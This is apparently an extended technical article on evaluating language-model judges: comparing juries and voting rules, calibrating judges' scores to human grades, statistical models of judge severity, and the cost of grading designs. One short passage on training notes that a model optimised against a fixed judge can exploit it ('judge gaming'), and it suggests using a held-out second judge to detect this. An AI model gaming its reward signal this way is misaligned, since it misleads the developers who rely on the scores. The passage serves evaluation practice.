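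Suppose each judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. The table compares independent judges with judges whose errors correlate at 0.4. In the correlated case, the judges are always right or wrong together on 40% of items and err independently on the rest. The figures for the average score assume normally distributed errors and a pass mark that gives a single judge these same error rates.

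| Rule | False accepts, independent | False rejects, independent | False accepts, correlated | False rejects, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Average score passes | 11.7% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 6.1% |
| Both must accept | 4.0% | 19.0% | 10.4% | 15.4% |
| Either may accept | 36.0% | 1.0% | 29.6% | 4.6% |
| Third judge decides splits | 10.4% | 2.8% | 14.2% | 5.7% |

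Averaging scores reduces both false accepts and false rejects, and so does using a third judge. Requiring both judges to accept an answer reduces false accepts but increases false rejects, and requiring only one to accept does the reverse. Using a third judge only when the first two disagree gives the same verdicts as a majority of three, because a third vote can't change a decision on which two judges agree. If half the answers are good, the third judge then has to grade only 25% of all answers when errors are independent, and 15% in the correlated case.

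The right rule depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how common bad answers are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are bad and the judges' errors correlate. Requiring both judges to accept an answer lets through about 10 bad answers, compared with 20 for a single judge, but rejects about 139 good ones, compared with 90. The second judge is worthwhile under this rule only if accepting a bad answer is more than about five times as harmful as rejecting a good one.

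A team could also cut false accepts by raising the pass mark for a single judge. Under the same assumptions, a single judge strict enough to accept only 10.4% of bad answers would reject 19.4% of good ones, compared with 15.4% for the pair. So the second judge helps, but less than a comparison with the original pass mark suggests.

In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested the strictest rule on code, accepting a database query only if every judge accepted it. Fifteen open-weight models wrote SQL queries for 82 requests, and the six that did best then judged the 492 queries those six had written. A query counted as correct if it returned the same results as a human-written query on ten separate databases. Ullah and Serwadda applied the rule to every possible jury of one to six judges.

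Each jury's score is Youden's J, the share of correct queries it accepted minus the share of incorrect ones it accepted. The best single judge scored just under 0.4, and the best pairs and trios did slightly better. Some judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. Juries of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected more correct ones. In the worked example above, requiring both correlated judges to accept also raises J only slightly, from 0.70 to 0.74.

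Ullah and Serwadda recommend a small unanimous jury over a single judge. Their results support this for a team that mainly fears false accepts, but are weak evidence that a jury is more accurate overall. The pair with the highest J was picked from 15 pairs and the best trio from 20, but the best single judge from only six, so the juries had more chances to do well by luck. Five of the six models that wrote queries also got almost every request right, which leaves few incorrect queries for estimating false accepts. Results also depended on which judges were combined, and some pairs had a J close to 1 on one model's queries but a much lower J on another's.

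### Two judges or three?

If one judge scores an answer 7 and another scores it 2, the average is 4.5, and the scores don't show which judge is wrong. A third score of 7 makes the 2 look like the outlier. The average of the three is 5.3, but the median is 7 and would still be 7 if the low score were 0.

The median of three judges protects against a single outlier, but it is less accurate than the average when no judge is an outlier. If the three judges are equally accurate and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the typical error of the median is 0.67 times a single judge's, compared with 0.58 times for the average of all three and 0.71 times for the average of just two. In this case, the median of three is only slightly better than the average of two.

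*MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) shows how little two judges can settle without an answer key. MIMEO is a program that turns a well-known expert's public work into a guidance file for an AI agent. Four judges compared 112 pairs of answers and chose the one in each pair that sounded more like the expert. One answer came from an agent with a MIMEO file, and the other from an agent with a persona written without sources.

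| Judge | MIMEO's share of the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.37 | Significantly below one half |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.41 | Significantly below one half |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.47 | No significant preference |
| GPT-5.6 Terra Pro | 0.51 | No significant preference |

With only Claude and Grok as judges, the study would have found that the MIMEO answers sounded less like the expert. With only DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, it would have found no difference. In each of the other four possible pairs, the two judges would have disagreed, and Kassis points out that with only two judges, you can't tell whether one is an outlier or the measure is unstable.

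Any three of the four judges would have produced a majority, but the result would have depended on which three were used. Two of the four possible trios would have voted that MIMEO did worse, and the other two that there was no difference. Using all four judges showed that the measure was unstable, but not which judges were right. Differences in severity accounted for only 2.0% of the variation in scores, while disagreement about particular pairs, including noise, accounted for 48.5%. On 20 questions that did have an answer key, all four judges gave MIMEO full marks.

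### Plain panels against their best member

The strongest result for simple pooling comes from German law exams. *GradeLegal* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) had 27 models grade 71 criminal-law and 16 public-law scripts on a scale of 0 to 18, and measured their agreement with experts' grades using quadratic weighted kappa. It also tested two panels, one of three large open-weight models and one of three smaller ones, using either the median or the lowest grade as the panel's score. In the following results, the judges had a sample solution and a rubric.

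| Panel and rule | Criminal law: best member | Criminal law: panel | Public law: best member | Public law: panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, median | 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.790 | 0.881 |
| Small models, median | 0.336 | 0.365 | 0.789 | 0.767 |
| Small models, lowest grade | 0.336 | 0.488 | 0.789 | 0.829 |

The largest gain over the panel's best member was 0.15, from taking the lowest grade in criminal law. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark of legal writing from the same group, describes this as a gain over any single model, but GPT-5 alone scored higher than either panel, with 0.599 in criminal law and 0.911 in public law. Pooling open-weight models is still useful to a law school that can't send students' scripts to an outside company, since the school can run them on its own computers.

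The large panel's results closely match the algebra of averaging. In public law, the accuracy of the panel's three members depended heavily on what the prompt contained.

| Prompt | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3 235B | DeepSeek V3.1 | Median of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | 0.113 | 0.153 | 0.501 | 0.144 |
| With sample solution | 0.423 | 0.450 | 0.600 | 0.494 |
| With rubric | 0.709 | 0.604 | 0.581 | 0.740 |
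| With both | 0.790 | 0.787 | 0.785 | 0.881 |

The panel did best when its members were almost equally good. With only general instructions, DeepSeek was far better than the other two judges, and they outvoted it. Sixteen scripts are too few to give precise values, but the pattern is what one would expect.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* has the clearest evidence against plain panels. It compares judges on nine sets of items with human labels, ranging from chemistry answers to dialogue. The panel's score was the median of the scores from GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, or their majority answer for yes-or-no questions. The paper compares the panel with the most accurate of four judges, those three and a decision model called Jev. The panel tied with the best judge on one set and did worse on the other eight, significantly so on three. The best judge had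 an advantage because it was chosen using the same items, but this can't plausibly explain the largest gap, 12.8 percentage points on essays by language learners. On those essays, Gemini matched the human grade about 30% of the time and the other two about 15%, so the median mostly followed the weaker judges.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also tests a cheaper combination, in which Jev or the Decider grades every item first and a second judge grades only the items on which the first was unsure. With the three inexpensive language models as second judges, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the cutoff for "unsure" was chosen on the same items used to measure the gain. The combination can improve on the second judge only on items where the first judge is confident and right and the second would have been wrong, and there were few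 such items when Jev went first. When the Decider went first, the combination beat its second judge by 17.4 points on the language learners' essays. But the Decider alone was already the best single judge on that set and five of the other eight, so the combination had little room to improve on the best single judge.

In Kohli's test of a nine-judge panel, the majority vote scored only 0.2 points higher than the panel's best judge on the main set and 6.5 points lower on another.

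Shared bias helps to explain why taking the lowest grade worked so well in criminal law. The large panel's median was at least a point too high on 67% of the scripts, and the small models' grades were probably too high as well. Taking the lowest grade offset some of that bias, which an average or a median could not do. In the rubric comparison, most judges were too strict. When Jev was added to the other three judges on HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, the panel finished 9.5 points behind the best judge if it took the lower of the two middle grades, but only 0.6 points behind if it took the higher. A team can't know whether to favor lower or higher grades without human grades, and if it has those, it can correct each judge's bias directly.

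### Weights learned from human labels

Panels look better when researchers use human labels to decide how much each judge counts. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system called Jury-on-Demand from ten older models. For each judge, they trained a classifier to predict whether the judge's score would be close to the human score, based on features of the item such as its length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system picks the judges with the highest predictions and averages their scores, weighted by those predictions.

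The system was tested on summaries and on answers written from retrieved text, with three qualities scored for each. The table gives Kendall's correlation with human scores, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

| Items and quality | Best single judge | Plain average of all ten | Learned jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
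| Summaries, relevance | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Answers, completeness | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Answers, groundedness | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Answers, relevance | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The plain average beat the best judge in only two of the six cases, by 0.01 each time. The learned jury beat the best judge in five. The paper's tables show Claude 3.7 Sonnet ahead of the jury on the groundedness of summaries, although its text reports a win for the jury in all six cases. One fixed set of learned weights for all items beat the best judge in only two cases, so the jury's advantage seems to come from choosing different judges for different items.

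Part of that advantage may be specific to the data. The largest gain, from 0.37 to 0.50, was for the completeness of answers. The team had made the incomplete answers by deleting sentences from complete ones, so length was a strong clue to the label. The classifiers could use length, and the single judges received no comparable training. A fairer test would also use the human labels to correct the best single judge. Adding judges did help, beyond the benefit of choosing them well, in the two of the six cases where the team varied the jury's size from one to nine. The correlation rose until the jury had about five to eight members. When the team trained the system on some subject areas and tested it on others, only some of what it had learned carried over.

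### The average member and the best member

Some of the conflict between studies comes from what they compare the panel with. An average is almost guaranteed to beat its typical member. For any item with true quality t, k judges' scores xᵢ and average score x̄,

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The left side is the squared error of the panel's score, and the first term on the right is the average squared error of its members. The last term is zero only if all the judges give the same score. If the true quality is 7 and two judges give 6 and 9, their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. The squared error of their mean score, 7.5, is 0.25. The equation holds however biased or correlated the judges are, so finding that a panel is better than its average judge shows little more than that the judges disagreed.

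Beating the best judge is much harder than beating the average one. In the study by Li and colleagues, ten judges scored the groundedness of answers. Their correlations with human scores averaged 0.41, and three were only 0.06 to 0.11. The plain average of the ten judges' scores had a correlation of 0.58, and the best single judge had one of 0.63. Using the panel was therefore far better than picking a judge at random, but using the best judge alone would have been better still for someone who already knew which one it was.

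A team can only sometimes tell in advance which judge will be best. In the rubric comparison, Gemini was the most accurate judge on seven of the nine sets, so testing the judges on one set would usually have identified the best one for the next. But choosing a judge by its results on a different task is risky. In Jury-on-Demand, Claude ranked first of ten judges at assessing whether summaries were grounded in their sources, but fifth at assessing whether they were complete. Gemma 3's correlation with human scores was 0.51 for the groundedness of summaries, close to Claude's 0.56, but 0.06 for the groundedness of answers, the lowest of the ten.

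A small set of labelled items from the task reduces that risk considerably. Suppose one judge is right on 80% of items and another on 75%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Testing both judges on 100 labelled items will identify the better one about 86% of the time, and choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by only five points.

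## Can two judges' scales be made comparable?

With a few dozen human-scored items, a team can remove most of a constant difference in severity between two judges. Adjusting the scale cannot make the judges agree about which answers are better. Sunkavalli's essay study, published in August 2026, measured both kinds of error and how much of each calibration removed.

### The essay-grading audit

Sunkavalli registered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting any data. Twelve model judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Brazilian practice essays for ENEM, the national school exam. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked. Each judge marked each of its essays three times. The study used 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

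On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, which gives the gap of 219 points out of 1,000. Yet their correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the other judges' correlations fell in the same narrow range. On the English essays, the gap between the most and least severe judge was 15% to 33% of the scale, compared with about 1% between the two people. Eleven judges would range more widely than two people, but by standard deviation the judges still differed 8 to 15 times as much.

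Differences between essays accounted for 60% of the variation in the Brazilian marks, constant differences in severity between judges for 17%, and judges' individual reactions to particular essays for 14%. Most of the rest was variation between runs. Adding a constant to each judge's marks can remove only the 17% due to severity.

Averaging repeated runs made the marks more stable, but not as accurate as a second trained person's. The best judge was more accurate than the second person on only one of the four English essay sets. Correcting for severity did not reliably change which judges agreed best with people.

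A judge's severity also depended on the task. Rewording the rubric left the judges in nearly the same order of severity in Portuguese (Kendall's correlation of 0.89) but not in English (0.56). Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed some judges' severity by almost 0.8 of a human standard deviation. A correction estimated with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

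### Three ways to align scores

The five answers from the ICC example show what each correction does. Suppose a person also scores them 5, 4, 7, 6 and 8. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square difference from the person's scores, and the ICC compares judge A with judge B.

| Scores | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Typical error | ICC(A,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
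| Judge A, raw | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 1.67 | 0.18 |
| Judge B, raw | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 2.90 | |
| Judge A, standardised | −1.17 | −0.75 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 1.34 | – | 0.98 |
| Judge B, standardised | −0.96 | −0.96 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.43 | – | |
| Judge A, quantile-matched | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Judge B, quantile-matched | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 0.63 | |
| Judge A, linear calibration | 4.40 | 4.97 | 6.11 | 6.68 | 7.82 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
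| Judge B, linear calibration | 4.57 | 4.57 | 6.36 | 6.36 | 8.14 | 0.46 | |

Standardising a judge's scores means subtracting the judge's average from each score and dividing by the judge's standard deviation. Judge A's average is 4.8 and its standard deviation is 2.39, so its score of 2 becomes (2 − 4.8)/2.39 = −1.17. This needs no human scores, but it assumes that the judges graded the same answers or sets of equal quality. If A graded weaker answers, standardising would hide that. A standardised score shows how an answer compares with the others in the set, not whether any of them is good. Standardising also gives both judges the same spread, even if one judge's scores vary mostly because of noise.

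Quantile matching replaces each score with the human score at the same position in the distribution. Forty per cent of B's scores are 8 or lower, and 40% of the human scores are 5 or lower, so B's 8 becomes a 5. In symbols, the new score is F_H⁻¹(F_J(x)), where F_J(x) is the share of the judge's scores at or below x and F_H⁻¹ finds the human score at that share. Rank matching is a simpler version that keeps only each answer's place in the order. Quantile matching can correct a scale that is compressed at one end, and it works even if people and the judge graded different items, as long as the sets are comparable. It doesn't check whether the judge gave its high scores to the right answers, so a judge that scored at random would still end up with the human distribution.

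Linear calibration does use the pairs. The team fits the line

human score ≈ a + b × judge's score

to an anchor set, where b is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores, and a makes the averages equal. For judge A, b is 13/22.8 = 0.57 and a is 6 − 0.57 × 4.8 = 3.26, so a score of 2 becomes 4.40. For judge B, b is 1.79 and a is −9.71. Before calibration, B's scores were further from the person's than A's, but afterwards they are closer. The errors in the table flatter both methods because the same five answers served to fit and to test them.

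Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, says this kind of calibration assumes that the anchors resemble the items the judge will grade later, and that neither the judge nor the human standard changes in the meantime. Morandi also treats a slope below about 0.3 as a sign that no correction can make the judge usable. That rule is safe only if people and the judge use the same scale with a similar spread. The correlation is a better test, because the slope b equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the standard deviations. For example, a judge that scores from 0 to 100 could correlate perfectly with a five-point human scale and have a slope of 0.04.

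A straight line cannot correct a curved relationship. With 100 anchors, a small neural network had no clear advantage over the line in Morandi's experiment. With 1,500 anchors, its average error was 0.32 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.36 for the line. But the "judge" was simulated with a curved distortion, and the reference scores came from GPT-4, so the gain may be different with real judges and people.

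None of these methods puts answers 1 and 2 in the person's order. Judge A prefers answer 2, and any correction that always turns a higher original score into a higher corrected score will preserve that preference. Judge B's tied scores stay tied. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) found the same in practice across 17 calibration methods and five sets of human ratings. The median rank correlation with people was 0.494 both before and after calibration.

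### Why standardising raises the ICC

Standardising both judges' scores raised the ICC(A,1) in the example from 0.18 to 0.98 without changing how either judge ranked the answers. Standardising gives both sets of scores an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This removes the differences in level and spread that lower the ICC(A,1), making it practically the same as Pearson's correlation.

The new value shows that the judges order and space the answers alike, but not that they would give the same scores. With a pass mark of 7, A still passes one answer and B still passes all five. Reporting the 0.98 as "excellent absolute agreement" would be a mistake unless the evaluation itself uses standardised scores. The team should also report the raw ICC, and should estimate any correction on different items from those used to measure agreement.

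*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, gives a simulated example in which Krippendorff's alpha between graders is below zero. It then estimates each grader's severity, subtracts it and recalculates alpha, which rises substantially. The paper presents the second value as the agreement one would see if the graders did not differ in severity, and uses the rise to show where the disagreement came from.

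Calibrating two judges to the same human scores raises their agreement for a similar reason, since it moves both judges' scores toward the same average. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to calibrate a panel of judges that had been stricter than the experts. Absolute agreement between the judges rose considerably. The range of scores also shrank, because the correction raised the low scores while the top score stayed at 5.

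Judges can share a scale and still be poor at telling good from bad. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) fitted a line for each judge using recorded conversations between strangers, then applied it to 200 calls about booking or changing a flight. For overall success, the average distance between the judges' score distributions fell from 1.44 to 0.29. But most of the judges were no better at identifying which of two calls had handled the task better than a rule that always chose the shorter one. That rule was right 65% of the time, while people were right 84% of the time.

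### How much error calibration removes

Sunkavalli fitted several corrections to anchor essays from the Brazilian set and measured their error on 400 other essays from it, repeating this over 200 random splits. This part of the study was not preregistered. The errors below are averages over the twelve judges. The last two columns show the results for Amazon's Nova Lite, the most severe of the cheap judges, at a pass mark of 600.

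| Correction, using 100 anchor essays | Typical error, in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
| Constant added to each mark | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Quantile matching | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The percentages are shares of all essays. Calibration removed most of the false fails but created many false passes. After calibration, 26% of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed. Sunkavalli concludes that none of these judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

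The errors closely match what the correlations predict. If human marks have a standard deviation of s and correlate at r with a judge's marks, the typical error is

- s × √(1 − r²) with the best straight line
- s × √(2(1 − r)) when the judge's average and spread match the human ones
- s when every essay gets the average human mark.

Here s was about 180 points and r averaged 0.52, which gives errors of 154, 177 and 180 points. Sunkavalli attributes the poor result for quantile matching to overfitting, but the formula predicts almost the same error even with unlimited anchors. When a judge correlates at only about 0.5 with people, spreading its marks as widely as human marks is hardly more accurate than giving every essay the same mark. The best line avoids this by pulling marks towards the average, so its marks are less spread out than human ones and understate how many essays are very good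 or very bad.

The formula also explains why the uncorrected judges, with an error of 191, did worse than giving every essay the same mark would have, and why calibration could not bring the error below about 154. The remaining error includes mistakes in the human marks, which came from practice websites that recorded only one set of marks per essay.

Subasic and colleagues judged quantile matching more favourably, ranking it first of 17 methods. It reduced the median average error by 31%, to 0.53 points on a five-point scale. Their ranking also counted exact matches and similarity to the human distribution, and they measured absolute error, which penalises large misses less than squared error does. A team that wants the right share of answers above a mark has good reason to prefer quantile matching, but fitting a line is usually the better choice for getting the most accurate score for each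 answer.

A few anchors give most of the benefit. Adding a constant reduced the error to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. More anchors are worthwhile when the group's average matters, because an error in the constant shifts that average by the same amount but hardly adds to the error for one essay. The constant is an average of differences with a standard deviation of about 160 points, so its standard error is about 160/√n, or 29 points with 30 anchors and 16 with 100. Züfle and colleagues recommend using a fixed set of 32 anchors that represents the full collection well, and matching each judge's average and spread to those of the human scores.

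Calibration also needs a consistent task. None of the methods Subasic and colleagues tried worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric, so a 4 on one may not mean the same as a 4 on another.

### When the judge model changes

A calibration can become wrong if the company hosting the judge updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and the average mark changed significantly in every pair.

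| Change of judge | Change in average mark | Correlation with human marks | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 | 0.32 to 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 | 0.36 to 0.35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 0.38 to 0.38 |

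The newer models ranked the essays about as well as the older ones or slightly better, but some were much harsher and others more lenient. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups of equal ability would see scores fall by 133 points, about three quarters of a standard deviation. Weighted kappa clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that it would stay the same while severity shifted. All the judges ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so changes in how the service ran the models may have contributed.

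The remedy is to grade the same fixed set of essays with each version. Because both versions grade the same essays, the differences between their scores vary much less than the differences between a judge's scores and people's. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point change in Opus took about 100. Calibrating each version on 100 essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, though the result was typically off by about 7 points in any one case.

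A team should save the old version's scores while it still has access to that version. Amazon withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study, so only eleven judges marked the English essays.

### Models with a term for each judge

Some statistical models jointly estimate the quality of answers and the severity of judges. They are most useful when judges grade different but overlapping sets of answers, because the shared answers show how the judges differ.

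The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing. Let P_k be the probability that judge j gives item i a score of k on criterion c. The model is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_i − α_j − δ_c − τ_k,

where θ_i is the item's quality, α_j the judge's severity, δ_c the difficulty of the criterion and τ_k the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Software finds the values that best fit all the scores. If judge A is one unit more severe than judge B, A's odds of giving any answer a 4 rather than a 3 are 37% of B's, because e⁻¹ is 0.37.

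The model assumes that a judge is equally severe with every answer and that all the judges distinguish good answers from bad ones equally well. It discards anything else as a residual. In Sunkavalli's data, a judge's marks on the five criteria depended on each other more than the model allows, so Sunkavalli used the model only descriptively. Ranking the judges by their average marks gave the same order of severity as the model did. When two judges have graded all the same answers, the model may therefore add little to a comparison of their averages.

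The model's residuals can still be informative. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted the model separately to 17 small open-weight judges and eight people who had rated 1,600 summaries on four qualities. The two groups' estimates of overall quality had a rank correlation of 0.37. After accounting for severity, the size of the differences between the ratings of each summary on each quality and the model's predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.09 between the groups. The ratings that were hard for the judges were therefore mostly different from those that were hard for people. The judges had more trouble with factual consistency and the people with coherence.

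Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the Rasch model to put nine language models on a human scale for hate speech. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then estimated only how severe each model was and where it moved from one answer to the next. When they instead built a scale from the models' ratings alone, its ranking of the comments correlated at 0.916 with the human one.

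They also found a fault that agreement statistics miss. On a well-functioning scale, each step up should be harder to reach than the last. For the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation, the steps were out of order, so the models were not using the five answers as five increasing levels. Yet their ratings for violence agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758. The usual solution is to merge some of the levels, and the researchers who built the human scale had already reduced these questions to two answers each.

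Item response theory is the wider family to which the Rasch model belongs. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the graded response model:

P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

The thresholds b_k show how good an answer must be to reach each score. The discrimination a, which the Rasch model treats as the same for everyone, shows how sharply the scores respond to quality. Choi and colleagues estimate both for four wordings of a judge's prompt, including one with typos. A judge that gives only 3s, 4s and 5s provides no information about the lower thresholds, so Choi and colleagues compare judges by the estimated quality of the answers instead.

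That comparison can have the same problem as standardising. Choi and colleagues assume an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 each time they fit the model. When they fit it to each judge separately, much of the difference in severity will go into the thresholds and won't appear in the quality estimates. Fitting the judges together, or fixing some items at known values, avoids this.

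They also conclude that a judge with a reliability below 0.7 lacks the basic ability to do the job. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on how much the answers differ. The results support Zhu, because all seven judges had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 on the yes-or-no question of whether dialogue was understandable, though many of them did far better when rating other qualities.

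Dubois and colleagues' framework at the UK AI Security Institute adds similar terms to an ordered regression. The model places each answer on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints that divide it into scores. An answer's position is

average + effect of the judge + effect of the system that wrote it + effect of the question,

and the researcher can add further terms, for example to test whether a judge favours a particular system or longer answers. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from weak assumptions about each effect and returns a range of plausible values for it. A team can thus compare two systems and correct for the judges' severity in one analysis, with the uncertainty about severity carried into the comparison. In the examples, all judges share the same cutpoints, so the judge's term removes a difference in severity but not in spread. All the data in the paper are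 simulated, which shows how the method works but not how much it helps with real judges.

### Rubrics and scales that need less correction

A team can avoid some of these differences by writing clearer criteria. Cochran's comparison of four criteria suggested that countable ones leave less room for a personal standard. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes how to find vague criteria by comparing people's and models' answers to a yes-or-no checklist, then rewriting the questions on which they differ and testing the new version in other subject areas. Counting isn't always practical, though. Dubois and colleagues point out that having judges count keywords would require someone to write a list for every question and allow for synonyms.

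Grading each criterion in a separate call can also help. When a judge grades several criteria at once, its overall impression may affect every grade, which psychologists call a halo effect. In a follow-up by Sunkavalli with six cheap judges, separate calls reduced the median leftover correlation between criteria from 0.31 to 0.16. People show the effect too, and on the same English essays, one of the two human raters had a halo effect at least as strong as any judge's.

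Giving judges a detailed prompt that describes what each score means helps on some tasks. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate sentences using prompts at three levels of detail. The most detailed prompt described each score and added examples and a procedure. For toxicity, it reduced the average bias from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, where the judges already agreed closely with people, it made almost no difference. The study changed the descriptions, examples and procedure together, so it does not show which of them helped.

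Pairwise comparison removes the need for a shared scale, but it doesn't always work better than separate scoring. In Züfle and colleagues' study, two judges comparing long conversations chose the first one about 90% of the time. One of them, Phi-4, picked the more successful conversation in 93.6% of clear cases when it scored the recordings separately, but in only 50% when it compared them.

The evidence for using fewer scale points is weaker than it may seem. Li and colleagues had graduate students and models score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The table shows the ICC(A,1) between the students' average scores and the models'.

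| Scale | All items | Sentence similarity | Moral choices | Chat answers (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.891 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.843 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.857 | 0.470 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which did best overall. But it beat 0–100 by only 0.013, and the best scale varied between tasks, each of which had just 25 items. Graders could use fractions on all three scales, so the study tested the range of numbers rather than how many points the scale had. Overall, 0–10 did worse than 0–100, when it should have done better if fewer points were better.

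Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a small advantage for finer scales. Scales of 0–1 and 0–100 had an average error of 0.44 points after conversion to the seven-point scale, compared with 0.55 for scales of 1–7 and −3 to 3. Some of the difference probably comes from rounding, because the human scores were averages over ten or more people and a judge restricted to whole numbers can't match an average of 4.5. On the −3 to 3 scale, judges also overrated toxicity by 0.31 points, perhaps because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of as the middle of the scale. Coarse scales can also produce many ties when the answers are close in quality, as happened in *PersEvalBench*.

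Both judges should use the same scale throughout, whichever one the team chooses. Li and colleagues measured how well each model's scores agreed across the three scales, after converting them to a common range. The ICC averaged 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for chat answers, where Mistral 7B's was only 0.48. On open-ended tasks, changing the scale can therefore alter a judge's scores in ways that multiplying by two or ten won't undo.

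## When is one judge enough, and how should a second be used?

One judge is enough when people have graded a sample of the same kind of items and the judge's errors on that sample are small enough for the decision being made. A second judge is most useful for cheaply checking whether a conclusion depends on the choice of judge. It is a poor substitute for human grades, whether or not the two judges agree.

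### Starting from the decision

The best design depends on what the team will do with the scores and on whether it has human labels.

| Use of the scores | With human labels | Without human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | One judge that reproduces the human ranking, plus a second for close comparisons | Two judges, with the ranking from each |
| Estimating a pass rate | One judge, corrected with the labels | Only a rate "according to this judge" |
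| Passing or failing single items | One judge for clear cases, people for the rest | Two judges, with people deciding splits |
| Training a model | One judge for training, another kept out of it, and regular human checks | The same two judges, but no test for shared errors |

For a ranking, the main danger is that a judge favors one system, so the second judge should, if possible, come from a company with no system in the comparison. The main danger for a pass rate is that the judge is too strict or too lenient, and only human labels can correct that.

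A model trained on a judge's scores learns to produce whatever the judge rewards, including answers it rewards by mistake. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust a judge's verdict, warns of "judge gaming" when developers optimise for a fixed judge. If the training judge's scores keep rising but those of a second judge not used in training don't, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both judges' scores rise, it still takes human review to tell whether the answers have improved.

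A good rubric matters more than an elaborate process. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues at RAND, 2026) compared five ways of prompting a single judge. Putting the whole rubric in one prompt usually worked best. On a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error was 10% of the scale with this method and 24% with the rubric split into a tree of smaller criteria. On student essays, its error was about three percentage points lower than that of three administrative assistants using the same rubric. Some smaller models did better when they checked items on a list separately. The study used older models and compared prompts, not numbers of judges, so it supports starting with one judge but doesn't show that a second is useless.

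### Five designs for 10,000 items

Suppose a judge call costs one cent and a human grade costs four dollars, or 400 times as much. Dev and colleagues roughly estimate that nonexpert graders cost more than 400 times as much as a judge at crowd-work rates and more than 1,000 times as much at RAND's own rates.

| Design | Judge calls | Cost | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
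| One judge, checked against 200 human labels | 10,000 | $900 | The judge's error rates | New items differ from the labelled ones |
| One judge, run three times | 30,000 | $300 | Random variation | The judge repeats its own biases |
| Primary judge, with a second on a random 10% | 11,000 | $110 | Differences in severity and ranking | Errors that both judges make go unnoticed |
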